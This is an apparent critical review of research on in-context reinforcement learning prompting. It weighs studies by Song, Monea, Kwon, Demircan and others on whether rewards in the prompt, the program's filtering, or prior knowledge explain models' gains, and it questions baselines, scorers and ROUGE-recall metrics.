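ICRL prompting had the highest score in four of the eight rows, tied for first in three and lost to Self-Refine in one, so the claim in the paper's main text that it consistently outperforms both baselines in all settings is too strong. Most of the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each test had 30 problems. A 10-point lead would then be a difference of only three problems.

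The reasoning model may have had little of its earlier work to learn from, because Song and colleagues cut earlier answers short so that at least 32 would fit. In a 32,000-token window, that leaves about 1,000 tokens for each answer, and a reasoning model often writes many times that.

The bigger concern is that the reward in these tests appears to depend on the answer key. Song and colleagues took the scorer from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) by Su, Yu and colleagues, who designed it for training models with reinforcement learning. It takes the question, the last line of the response and the reference answer, and returns either a verdict of 0 or 1 or a probability that the response is correct.

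An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can't get far by guessing and ruling out wrong numbers. The scores are more useful for showing whether an earlier attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, it can use the scores to find the correct answer and repeat it. Without them, it has to judge which of its answers is correct. A probability score might also indicate how close a wrong answer looks to the right one, but the scorer can't give credit for good reasoning because it sees only the last line.

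Earlier research on self-correction had the same problem. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) describes work showing that the reported gains often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. With a scorer like this, the obvious alternative is to sample independent answers until one scores high. Song and colleagues left Best-of-N out of the mathematics tests, so the table doesn't show whether ICRL prompting would beat it. They also don't say whether a problem counts as solved when any attempt is right or only when the last one is.

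### When the model marks its own work

In the Game of 24 and the writing task, the model scores its own answers. Song and colleagues expect this to work because evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one, but they also expect the best achievable performance to be lower than with outside feedback. If a model is wrong about what makes an answer good, its scores will reflect that error.

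Mirzaei tested a simpler form of self-evaluation. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes each wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, then chose one as the most likely to be correct. Mirzaei compared each model's choice with the most common answer among the same eight solutions. The figures are percentages correct on 150 questions from each test.

| Model size | Test | Model chooses | Most common answer |
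|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Counting did better in every row, but the differences for the 7B model were small enough to be due to chance. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time. GPT-4.1's scores could well be useful, because it is much more capable than any of these models and checking a step in the Game of 24 is easier than judging a whole proof. The result still shows that self-evaluation can waste computation when the model is a poor judge. It also doesn't support using self-scores on essays, which have no common answer to count as a check.

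Researchers are still developing methods that rely on self-scoring. In *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model score its own answers and use the scores to revise them. They also prove that a very simple attention network, with suitable pretraining, can imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm on a class of bandit problems. The proof doesn't extend to large general-purpose models that are only prompted.

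### An independent check

Kwon and colleagues come closest to an independent replication. They ran the basic loop with Qwen-3.5-9B on ScienceWorld tasks and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, using three random seeds. Each prompt contained at most ten earlier attempts. On all three benchmarks, the average score per attempt was clearly higher than with independent attempts. Because they measured the score of each attempt, not the best score so far, this is good evidence that showing a model its earlier attempts can improve the next one. They didn't repeat the Game of 24 or the writing task, or give both methods the same number of tokens.

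The benefit varied widely between models. In a separate test, Kwon and colleagues showed six models five independent attempts at a programming problem, with their scores, and then scored the next answer. The history brought no improvement in 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem. Llama 3.1 8B failed to improve on 50 of its 60 problems, compared with 21 for GPT-5-mini. Some of the problems without improvement may have been too easy or too hard for any method to make a difference.

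They also tested whether working in rounds produces a better history. If each round builds on the last, the history from a full run should help more than the same number of independent attempts. With ten attempts in the prompt, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 0.245 on MBPP+ with the history from a full run and 0.250 with independent attempts. In ScienceWorld, where their scoring allows negative totals, it averaged −42.2 with the history from a full run and −32.5 with independent attempts. The history from a full run was no better, and possibly worse.

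If the same holds for Song and colleagues' tasks, a program could generate several answers at once, show them all to the model and ask for one more, which would be much faster than 50 sequential rounds. It may not hold, because Kwon and colleagues' agent had to choose each ScienceWorld action without written reasoning, and GPT-4.1 may be better at building on its own work.

### The same budget spent on more attempts

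ICRL prompting costs more than Best-of-N for the same number of attempts, because the model has to process a longer prompt each time. By the end of the fiftieth round, it has written 50 attempts and read 0 + 1 + … + 49 = 1,225. If reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, the whole run, excluding scoring, costs about as much as writing 356 attempts, or seven times as much as Best-of-N with 50. A 90% discount on text the system has already processed would reduce the ratio to a little under two.

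A fair test on the Game of 24 would therefore give Best-of-N between 90 and 350 attempts. If GPT-4.1 really had no chance on half the puzzles, more attempts would not help, and ICRL prompting would keep its advantage. But if it had a 1% chance on each of those puzzles, it would solve nearly all of them in 350 attempts.

Song and colleagues plot results against cost in dollars only for ScienceWorld. There, ICRL prompting still outperforms the other methods once the budget is large enough, despite its longer prompts. For mathematics, they note that a numerical score takes about a thousandth of the computation of long written feedback, and that Self-Refine and Reflexion had nearly twice the computing budget. ICRL prompting therefore looks efficient compared with those two methods, but not necessarily compared with independent attempts.

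Self-Refine and Reflexion may also be weak baselines. Mirzaei compared seven methods against a majority vote over repeated samples, with the same number of generated tokens for each side. No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points lower than the vote on GSM8K and 6.3 points lower on MATH-500. A version of Reflexion that always retried scored 5.5 and 10.1 points lower.

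Mirzaei's results show that beating Self-Refine is weak evidence of beating repeated sampling. Song and colleagues' ICRL prompting might still beat it, since Mirzaei tested neither that method nor models that received outside rewards. Counting only generated tokens also favours methods in which the model rereads earlier answers. When Mirzaei included the input tokens for self-judged Best-of-N, its deficit with the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points, and ICRL prompting involves far more rereading.

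Revision can beat extra sampling at a fixed budget when the feedback is better and the model is trained to use it. *OProver* (2026) tested this on formal proofs, which a compiler checks automatically, by making fewer separate attempts and revising each one more times within the same total budget. On most benchmarks, results kept improving up to 16 rounds of revision. On PutnamBench, the hardest, about eight rounds worked best, because each attempt was unlikely to succeed and longer revision left room for fewer attempts. The compiler's messages describe what is wrong with a proof, so this result can't show that a number alone would be enough.

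## Is the reward itself doing the work?

The reward has an effect, but much of that effect comes from the program using it to choose what the model sees. Models also respond to the rewards in their prompts, strongly in some experiments and almost undetectably in others. Three groups have tested prompted models by deleting, reversing or otherwise falsifying the rewards, and they reached different conclusions.

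| | Monea and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A stream of texts to label | One task, repeated | One task, repeated |
| Main model in these tests | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Reward in the prompt | A sentence: right or wrong | Numbers, sometimes one per step | One number per attempt |
| Tampering | Removed; all inverted; a tenth inverted | All set to zero; removed, with an instruction to explore | Flipped; random; removed |
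| Main measure | Accuracy on new texts | Best score so far | Score of each attempt |
| Conclusion | The reward drives the learning | Performance drops without it | It makes little difference |

### Selection by the program

In Naive+ and Stochastic ICRL, the program uses the reward to decide which episodes to keep, and the prompt then repeats it as a sentence of praise. A model that ignored the praise could still learn the task from the queries and their correct labels. The supervised runs used as an upper bound had correct examples with no praise, and they reached the highest accuracy.

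To test the reward's effect, Monea and colleagues varied the episodes the program kept and the verdicts it showed. The table gives Llama's final accuracy. Its starting accuracy was 17.2% on Banking77 and 24.6% on CLINC150 with a random tenth of the history, and about 15% and 9% with the full history, where the temperature was higher.

| Episodes kept | Verdicts shown | Banking77, random tenth | CLINC150, random tenth | Banking77, full history | CLINC150, full history |
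|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong | None | 30.8 | 38.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Right and wrong | All inverted | 28.2 | 44.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Right and wrong | A tenth inverted | 39.4 | 58.6 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Right and wrong | True | 45.8 | 58.2 | 18.4 | 17.0 |
| Right only | True | 66.0 | 81.4 | 64.8 | 83.6 |

Monea and colleagues don't specify which episodes they kept in the runs without verdicts, but the program almost certainly kept every answer and left out only the verdicts. With the full history, accuracy on Banking77 fell to 3.4%. If the program had still deleted the wrong answers, the prompt would have contained only correct examples, and accuracy should have risen about as much as it did with Naive+.

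The "no reward" runs lacked both the filter and the verdicts that Naive+ and Stochastic ICRL had. Comparing the first and fourth rows, where the program kept right and wrong answers alike, better shows what the model gains from reading the verdicts. With a random tenth of the history, true verdicts raised final accuracy by 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150. Deleting the wrong answers raised it by another 20 and 23 points. With the full history, the verdicts added 15 and 11 points, and the filter added 46 and 67.

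So Llama did use the verdicts, although the program's filter helped more. These differences only approximate how much each contributed, because each run builds its own history. If the verdicts help a model a little, it gives more correct answers, which then become examples. Over the Banking77 run with a random tenth, Llama gave 4,057 correct answers with true verdicts and 2,868 with none.

Without rewards, accuracy fell with the full history but rose by about 14 points on both datasets with a random tenth of it. That rise is nearly half of what Llama gained with true rewards and no filter. Monea and colleagues call the gains without rewards negligible, which is fair only for the full history. The gains probably arose because constrained decoding makes every guess a real label, so even a record of guesses without rewards shows the model which labels exist.

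Inverted verdicts mark every wrong answer as right and every right answer as wrong. Llama still finished 11 points above its starting accuracy on Banking77 and 20 points above it on CLINC150, where it also did better than with no verdicts. That advantage over no verdicts may be chance, since each figure comes from a single run. The inverted verdicts may also have helped, because they still separate right answers from wrong ones, only with the two verdicts swapped.

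When Monea and colleagues inverted only a tenth of the verdicts, accuracy fell by 6 points on Banking77 but didn't fall on CLINC150. An application could probably tolerate the occasional wrong click from a user.

They also replaced the label names with arbitrary numbers, so that the model couldn't guess a label from its meaning. Without rewards, accuracy didn't rise at all, which they take as confirmation that the reward drives the learning. It probably does, but these runs presumably lost the filter too, so the result doesn't show whether the model has to read the reward.

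The missing experiment would keep only the successes and delete their rewards. I expect accuracy would barely change. If so, a model could achieve the most quoted gains in this research without being shown any rewards. Song and colleagues call this kind of method, in which the agent imitates only its successes, "filtered behavior cloning" and consider it closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning.

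### A test without the filter

Kwon and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology kept both good and bad attempts, so the reward could affect the next attempt only if the model read it. Their study has the most varied controls of the three. It used 40 tasks each from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and ScienceWorld, with 50 rounds per programming problem and 10 per ScienceWorld task. The abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the results cover these three.

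They compared four versions of the prompt:

- **True:** each attempt has its real score.
- **Flipped:** the scale is upside down, so a program that passes 90% of its tests gets 0.1.
- **Random:** each score is a random draw from the scores that occur in the task.
- **None:** the attempts appear without scores.

All four did clearly better than independent attempts on every benchmark, and their curves stayed close together across the rounds. Flipped scores did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. The table shows how much true scores added in the final round, with 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points of tests passed for the programming problems and in game points for ScienceWorld.

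| Benchmark | True minus random | True minus none |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +0.5 (−6.4 to 7.5) | +3.7 (−5.6 to 13.0) |
| MBPP+ | +2.8 (−4.2 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.4 to 9.1) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.8 (−9.4 to 7.9) | +2.0 (−6.7 to 10.6) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. Kwon and colleagues argue that even the upper ends are small fractions of the total improvement over independent attempts, but they show that improvement only in a graph, so the claim is hard to check. It also seems too strong. On MBPP+, showing attempts at the right problem instead of a different one raised the average score by 12.8 points, so a benefit of 9.8 points from the scores would be large. They report no such test for flipped scores, where an effect should be easiest to find.

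In the test of six models mentioned earlier, Kwon and colleagues kept the five attempts in the prompt the same and changed only the scores. This removes the feedback loop that complicates Monea and colleagues' comparison. Kwon and colleagues classed an improvement as reward-sensitive if the model did better with true scores than with either random or flipped ones. Only 14 of the 360 combinations of model and problem qualified. In another 133, the model improved but did as well with at least one kind of false score as with true ones.

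The figure of 14 is weaker evidence against the reward than it looks. If the scores made no difference, each of the three versions should come out on top in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49. The true one did so in only 14, which suggests that ties were very common, most likely because the new programs passed every test whatever the scores were. On problems like these, even a model that relied heavily on the scores would count as insensitive to them.

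Kwon and colleagues applied the same categories to the runs where attempts accumulated. On MBPP+, true scores beat both false versions in half of the tasks that improved. That is more than the one third expected by chance, but with at most 40 tasks the difference could easily be luck.

### Corrupted attempts

If the scores matter so little, something else in the history must produce the improvement. To find out what, Kwon and colleagues damaged the attempts themselves. They shuffled the middle of each attempt, spliced pieces of two attempts together, or inserted a random token that broke the program. The table gives the average score of Qwen-3.5-9B with ten attempts in the prompt.

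| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| History from a full run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, spliced | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a random token | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

They conclude that the surface form of an attempt matters more than its correctness, as long as it is a real attempt at the right task. The MBPP+ results show that the model doesn't need a working program, but a broken program can still contain most of a solution. One published example splices two correct programs for computing Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. The spliced program doesn't run, but its method is clear and a model could repair it.

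The ScienceWorld results are weaker evidence. The intact history helped no more than attempts at a different task did, so there was little benefit for the shuffling to remove.

### Which attempts the model copies

When Kwon and colleagues counted exact copies, they found clearer signs that the model responds to the scores. The table extends the earlier copying test and shows how often Qwen-3.5-9B reproduced the best and the worst of the same ten attempts.

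| What the prompt contained | Copies of the best | Copies of the worst |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Attempts without scores | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with random scores | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Attempts with flipped scores | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Attempts with all scores zero | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Attempts with true scores | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| True scores, after a short written thought | 5.7% | 1.3% |
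| True scores, with that attempt placed last | 13.2% | 3.2% |

The model copied the worst attempt more often than the best when the scores were missing or false, but copied the best more often when the scores were true. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learning algorithm would also do this, but they consider the effect too small to matter much.

The paper estimates that the score's effect is 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Including the worst attempt in the prompt without a score raised its log probability by 0.416 per token, and adding a true or a flipped score changed that increase by at most 0.058. But the gap between a true and a flipped score is about twice that change, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt.

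The score appears to have a larger effect when measured by the number of copies. Showing the best attempt raised its share of the new programs by 0.7 points, and adding true scores raised it by a further 1.2. These shares are all small, and Kwon and colleagues give no margins of error for them.

The last two rows of the table deserve more attention than the paper gives them. After writing a short thought, the model copied the best attempt more than four times as often as the worst. Placing the best attempt at the end of the prompt made the model copy it much more often, but placing the worst attempt there had little effect. The model could be using the scores or recognising good code. Repeating both tests with flipped scores would show which it is doing.

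### Why the results differ

Kwon and colleagues' results differ less from Monea and colleagues' than the papers' conclusions suggest. In Monea and colleagues' experiment, Llama also improved without verdicts when it saw a random tenth of its history. The difference is that true verdicts added 15 to 19 points in that experiment, while true scores added at most a few points on average in Kwon and colleagues' tests.

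One likely reason is the task. In a stream of bank queries, a wrong episode pairs a query with a false label, and only the reward reveals the mistake. When a model repeats one task, a failed attempt is often partly right, such as a program that passes most of its tests. The model can also judge the attempt by reading the code. In ScienceWorld, the simulation describes the result of each action in words, so deleting the scores leaves most of the feedback. A reward should help most when it provides information the model can't work out from the rest of the prompt.

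The wording of the reward also matters. Monea and colleagues expressed rewards as sentences. In another ScienceWorld test, Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with four phrases, from "failure" to "success". Flipping the phrases clearly lowered performance, although flipping the numbers had made no detectable difference. Qwen-3.5-9B seems to use a phrase like "partial failure" better than a score like 0.3, at least when it has no chance to reason, as in ScienceWorld, where it had to reply with a single action and no explanation.

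None of this explains the disagreement with Song and colleagues, who also used repeated tasks and numerical rewards and also tested ScienceWorld. They prompted the model to aim for a higher reward, which Kwon and colleagues didn't do in their programming prompt. But Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld prompt did include an instruction to imitate high-scoring attempts, and the scores still made no clear difference.

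Part of the explanation may be that Song and colleagues never removed the rewards without changing something else. In one test, they set every reward to zero. In the Game of 24, this marks even a perfect first step as hopeless, so a drop in performance could come from that false information. In the other test, they removed the rewards but also told the model in every round to give a completely different answer. The full method alternates this instruction with one to improve on the best attempts, so a lower score could come from the missing instruction to improve.

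Song and colleagues' running maximum also favours variety, because it counts only the best attempt so far. If true rewards make attempts more varied without making them better on average, the running maximum would show a benefit that Kwon and colleagues' average would not. Song and colleagues also plot the score of each attempt for these tests, but base their main argument on the running maximum. Kwon and colleagues could check this explanation by calculating the running maximum from their existing records.

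Song and colleagues' study also used more detailed rewards, with scores for individual steps in two of the three tasks in these tests. A fair comparison would use the same steps and rewards with both models, since GPT-4.1 may be better than a 9-billion-parameter model at using numbers.

Selection by the program seems to help in every setting. In another test on the programming problems, Kwon and colleagues filled the prompt with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring attempts, and the highest-scoring ones worked better. If the program selected by flipped scores, it would show the model its worst attempts every time, so false scores would do far more damage than in their main experiment.

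### Attention to high and low scores

A different approach is to look inside the model for a response to the reward. Song and colleagues did this by examining the attention heads of Qwen3-32B on the writing task. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that control how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one.

One experiment used five stories for each of 100 writing tasks and gave each story a random score of 1 or 10. A second prompt contained the same stories, but every score was 1. The experiment measured how much the attention to each story differed between the two prompts, and whether that difference was correlated with the score. Using random scores ruled out the possibility that the attention heads were responding to the quality of the writing.

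Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Attention to stories that scored 10 was higher in 249 of these heads and lower in 348. Song and colleagues see this as evidence that the model processes rewards across many heads and learns from failures as well as successes.

The correlations may be very weak. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of 0.09 is statistically significant but explains less than 1% of the variation in attention. Song and colleagues report how many heads passed the test but not how strong the correlations were. The heads were also tested on the same prompts and scores, so the number passing by chance could vary much more than it would if the tests were independent.

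It is also unclear whether the heads respond to the reward or only to the digits. "10" is longer than "1" and stands out among several 1s. Each head has a fixed amount of attention, so if more goes to the "10", less is left for the story beside it, which would look like a preference for low-scoring stories. This could account for some of the 348 heads.

Changing the word before the number would distinguish these possibilities. If the same heads responded to "Page: 10" as to "Reward: 10", they would be tracking digits. If the prompt had "Penalty: 10", heads that track a story's value should reverse their preference.

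Even a head that tracks the reward may not affect what the model writes. Testing this requires an intervention, such as switching off the 597 heads and checking whether the model still improves from round to round. As a control, the experimenter would switch off 597 other heads in the same layers. Song and colleagues report no such test.

### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, did intervene on the model. They looked for a specific quantity from reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things have turned out than the agent expected:

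δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. The action brings an immediate reward *r* and leads to a new state *s′*. The maximum is the value of the best action *a′* available in that new state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The Q-learning algorithm adds a fraction of δ to its estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*) after every step.

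The error can be positive even when there is no immediate reward. Suppose an agent expects 0.3 from going left. It gets no reward for the move but arrives in a state where the best action is worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42, so the agent raises its estimate for going left.

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a task with this structure. The model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again and received a reward. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random moves in the first seven episodes to help it explore. It did much better than chance and often found the best sequence. Q-learning described its choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards.

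A rule based on repeating earlier actions fit the model's choices worse than chance, which counts against simple copying in this task. But this result is odd, because a rule that can set the weight on repetition to zero should be able to match chance. The version tested may have been too rigid to be a fair test.

To search the model's internal activity, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down each layer's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best-matching feature, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning algorithm's errors. Since it was the best of a very large number of features, some of that correlation may be luck.

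The interventions are more convincing. When Demircan and colleagues set this one feature to zero, the model earned less reward and its choices looked less like Q-learning. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, features in later layers tracked the expected rewards and errors less closely. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that had the lowest correlation, and this did not make the choices less like Q-learning. But a feature with such a low correlation may seldom be active, so a control feature as active as the original would make a stronger comparison.

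In another experiment with altered rewards, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent navigating a five-by-five grid and predicted the agent's next move. Its predictions were worse when the record contained random rewards, although the moves were identical. So a pretrained model can use numerical rewards in a prompt, at least to predict another agent's moves. Switching off four of Llama's features that tracked the agent's errors also made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off four unrelated features had very little effect.

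The same kind of error signal appeared when Llama learned, without rewards, which items tend to follow one another in a long sequence. A temporal-difference signal is therefore evidence of a general way of learning to predict, and rewards may be only one of the things the model predicts this way.

Model size may also matter. Llama 3 8B stayed at about chance in the two-step task that the 70B model learned. Most of Kwon and colleagues' evidence comes from a model with about 8 billion parameters, and they note that they tested nothing above 100 billion. Repeating their main experiment with a much larger model would show whether the score has no effect on prompted models in general or only on small ones.

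## Is the improvement learning, or retrieval of what the model already knew?

The improvement is partly learning and partly retrieval, and the balance depends on how much the model already knows about the possible answers. When Monea and colleagues replaced the label names with meaningless numbers, their models still learned some of the new pairings, which no training text could have contained. But they learned them much more slowly than ordinary names, so the fastest gains in this research probably rely heavily on prior knowledge.

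### Four ways for a score to rise

"Learning" and "retrieval" are too vague to test. Four narrower explanations make different predictions, and the bank's program can illustrate each of them:

- In task recognition, the prompt lets the model identify a task it can already do. A few examples show that the answers are short names for banking problems, and the model's knowledge of banking does the rest.
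- In task learning, the model picks up a rule that its training didn't supply, for example that this bank files late cards under "label_1042".
- In search, the model could already give the right answer on some attempts, and the rewards only identify which attempts those were.
- In reward-driven policy improvement, the model compares high-scoring and low-scoring attempts and works out what would score higher still.

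More than one of these can happen in the same run. A model might recognise most of the bank's categories from their names, find a few by guessing, and learn that the bank uses one name in an odd way. Task learning also doesn't require the model to read any rewards, because correct examples are enough to teach a rule.

### What ordinary examples teach

The same question arose earlier about prompts with worked examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022), which Kwon and colleagues cite, found that in-context learning still works when the labels in the examples are random. Random labels can't teach the correct rule, so those examples must help in some other way, such as by showing what the inputs and answers look like.

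Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced the terms "task recognition" and "task learning" in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* and measured the two separately on a range of classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. Recognition alone gave respectable accuracy, but it didn't improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared only as models grew, and it kept improving with more examples.

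This suggests a rough test for the reward loop. If accuracy levels off after a few examples, the model has probably recognised the task, and if it keeps rising, the model is probably learning. Llama's accuracy on bank queries was still rising after thousands of rounds, which fits learning better than recognition. But new label names keep entering the prompt during such a run, so part of the slow rise could come from the model recognising one category after another.

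Theory also gives a reason to expect recognition to be fast. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) treat training text as a mixture of hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on such a mixture can pick up one of those tasks from a limited number of examples, and they conclude that this is more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. If a model can do a million tasks, singling one out takes about 20 bits of information, which three or four correctly labelled bank queries could in principle provide.

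Which ability a model has depends on its training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions and varied how diverse the functions were. With little diversity, the networks handled only functions like those in training, but past a certain level they switched to a solution that worked for all linear functions. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition correlated with worse in-context learning.

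Recent studies mostly place in-context learning somewhere between pure retrieval and pure learning. Monea and colleagues consider it well established that models can learn new tasks in context, but one of the papers they cite for this, by Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), has the more guarded title *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

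In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. In experiments that controlled for memorisation, pretraining, and the style and wording of the prompt, models had only a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks, and their accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. De Wynter attributes this to models deducing patterns from regularities in the prompt, which makes them sensitive to changes in the data distribution. A model can therefore learn from its prompt, but not reliably across tasks.

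### Labels with no meaning

Monea and colleagues tested learning from rewards more directly by replacing every label with "label_" and a random number from 1000 upwards, so "card arrival" might become "label_1042". Because the numbers were random, the model could not connect late cards to that label from its training text or from the name.

In one version, the model started with an empty prompt, as before. In the other, the prompt began with one correct example of each label. The table shows percentage accuracy at the start and end of the runs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The ceiling is again the accuracy with as many correct examples as fit in the prompt, now with the meaningless labels.

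| Model and dataset | Naive+, no examples | Stochastic, no examples | Stochastic, one example per label | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Banking77 | 2.0 → 45.4 | 1.8 → 35.0 | 3.0 → 58.4 | 78.0 |
| Llama, CLINC150 | 0.8 → 27.6 | 0.2 → 16.2 | 0.6 → 65.0 | 88.6 |
| Llama, NLU | 1.0 → 47.6 | 1.0 → 42.8 | 16.2 → 72.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama, TREC | 11.8 → 79.0 | 3.0 → 83.8 | 23.8 → 84.0 | 88.6 |
| Llama, TREC-fine | 8.0 → 14.4 | 3.4 → 25.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 61.2 |
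| Gemini, Banking77 | 1.4 → 17.4 | 1.4 → 21.4 | 44.0 → 79.2 | 90.2 |
| Gemini, CLINC150 | 0.2 → 14.4 | 0.8 → 6.0 | 43.4 → 85.8 | 96.4 |
| Gemini, NLU | 4.4 → 21.8 | 5.0 → 29.0 | 48.0 → 79.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini, TREC | 10.4 → 90.0 | 7.2 → 87.6 | 49.4 → 87.2 | 94.6 |
| Gemini, TREC-fine | 0.6 → 13.0 | 0.2 → 6.0 | 13.8 → 63.6 | 86.0 |

Llama's accuracy on CLINC150 rose modestly, from 0.8% to 27.6%, but the improvement can't be retrieval because the reward was the only source of information about which number goes with which request. Accuracy didn't rise at all without rewards, so the queries alone weren't enough.

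With one example per label, accuracy remained well below the ceiling for some models and datasets, although the paper reports that it nearly reaches the ceiling on all tasks and models. Llama finished 20 points below the ceiling on Banking77 and 24 below it on CLINC150, and on TREC-fine it reached 3.6% against a ceiling of 61.2%. Gemini and Qwen2.5 7B came closer, but both still finished 19 points or more below the ceiling on at least one dataset.

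Llama's prompt contained one correct example of each of the 150 labels in CLINC150, but its accuracy started at 0.6%, no better than chance. Accuracy stayed negligible for about 3,000 rounds, then climbed to 65%. So the loop added a great deal beyond the examples.

Meaningful names seem to help mainly with finding the right answers, and much less with learning from them. Replacing the CLINC150 names with numbers lowered Llama's ceiling only from 94.4% to 88.6%, but it lowered the result with Naive+ from 83.6% to 27.6%. Llama could learn an arbitrary code quite well from a full set of correct examples, but it had trouble producing those examples by guessing.

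The contrast is sharper with Gemini, which got 43.4% on CLINC150 with one example per label. It was clearly better than Llama at using examples, but without them it scored lower than Llama on Banking77, CLINC150 and NLU with both methods. Its weakness was finding the labels, since it reached 88–90% without examples on TREC, where a blind guess is right one time in six.

Even in this test, the model can rely heavily on prior knowledge, because only the numbers are new. The categories are familiar, so the model can already group "Where is my new card?" with "The card you posted hasn't come" and copy the label of the most similar query in its prompt. A harder test would also make the categories arbitrary, for example by grouping queries by the number of letters in their third word, so that copying labels from queries with similar meanings wouldn't help.

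### How much a verdict can teach

The earlier calculation in bits helps explain why the meaningless labels were so slow to learn. A correct example picks out one of 77 equally likely labels, which provides about 6.27 bits. A verdict on a blind guess is nearly always "wrong", so on average it provides only

(1/77) × log₂ 77 + (76/77) × log₂(77/76) ≈ 0.081 + 0.019 = 0.10 bits

A correct example is therefore worth about 63 verdicts on blind guesses.

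Prior knowledge reduces the information the model needs and makes each verdict more informative. Suppose the model can tell from the label names that a query about a late card must belong to one of four labels. Its knowledge has then supplied 4.27 of the 6.27 bits, leaving 2 to find. A guess among four labels is right a quarter of the time, so its verdict provides 0.81 bits on average, about eight times as much as the verdict on a guess among all the labels.

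The calculation is even less favourable to Naive+, which discards every failure. A request matching a given CLINC150 label arrives about once in 150 rounds, and a blind guess is then right once in 150 tries, so the first correct example of that label takes 22,500 rounds on average. The run had only 10,000. By the end, a blind guesser would have found a correct example for about 36% of the labels. Llama's accuracy of 27.6% is in the same range.

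The same estimate gives about 81% of the labels for Banking77. All the models achieved well below this, likely because of exploration collapse. For TREC's six labels, the average wait is only 36 rounds, which fits the high accuracy there. These estimates are rough because they assume that all labels are equally common and that guesses are completely blind.

On CLINC150 with Naive+, Llama gave 7,720 correct answers over a run with the real label names and 1,493 with meaningless ones. Random guessing would have given about 67, so the 1,493 are evidence of learning. Most of the other roughly 6,200 correct answers depended on the model's knowledge of what the names meant.

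### Abstracts the model had never seen

Song and colleagues tried to rule out retrieval in a different way, by testing GPT-4.1 mini on 30 research papers published after its training cutoff. They gave the model only the titles and asked it to write the abstracts. After each attempt, the model received a numerical reward for how much of the real abstract it had reproduced. They argue that the model can't succeed here by searching its existing knowledge, so any improvement has to come from the reward.

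| Method | Final score |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 independent attempts | 0.44 |
| Self-Refine | 0.45 |
| Reflexion | 0.46 |
| ICRL prompting, 200 rounds | 0.59 |

The score is ROUGE-recall, the fraction of a reference text's words, or short sequences of words, that also appear in the new text. Song and colleagues don't specify which version of ROUGE they used. The simplest version counts single words.

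Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so adding words to an answer can raise its score but never lower it. Suppose the real abstract is "We show that larger models forget less." The answer "Larger models forget less" contains four of its seven words and scores 0.57. A rambling answer such as "We show that this is a study of larger and smaller models that learn, forget more and less" contains all seven and scores 1.

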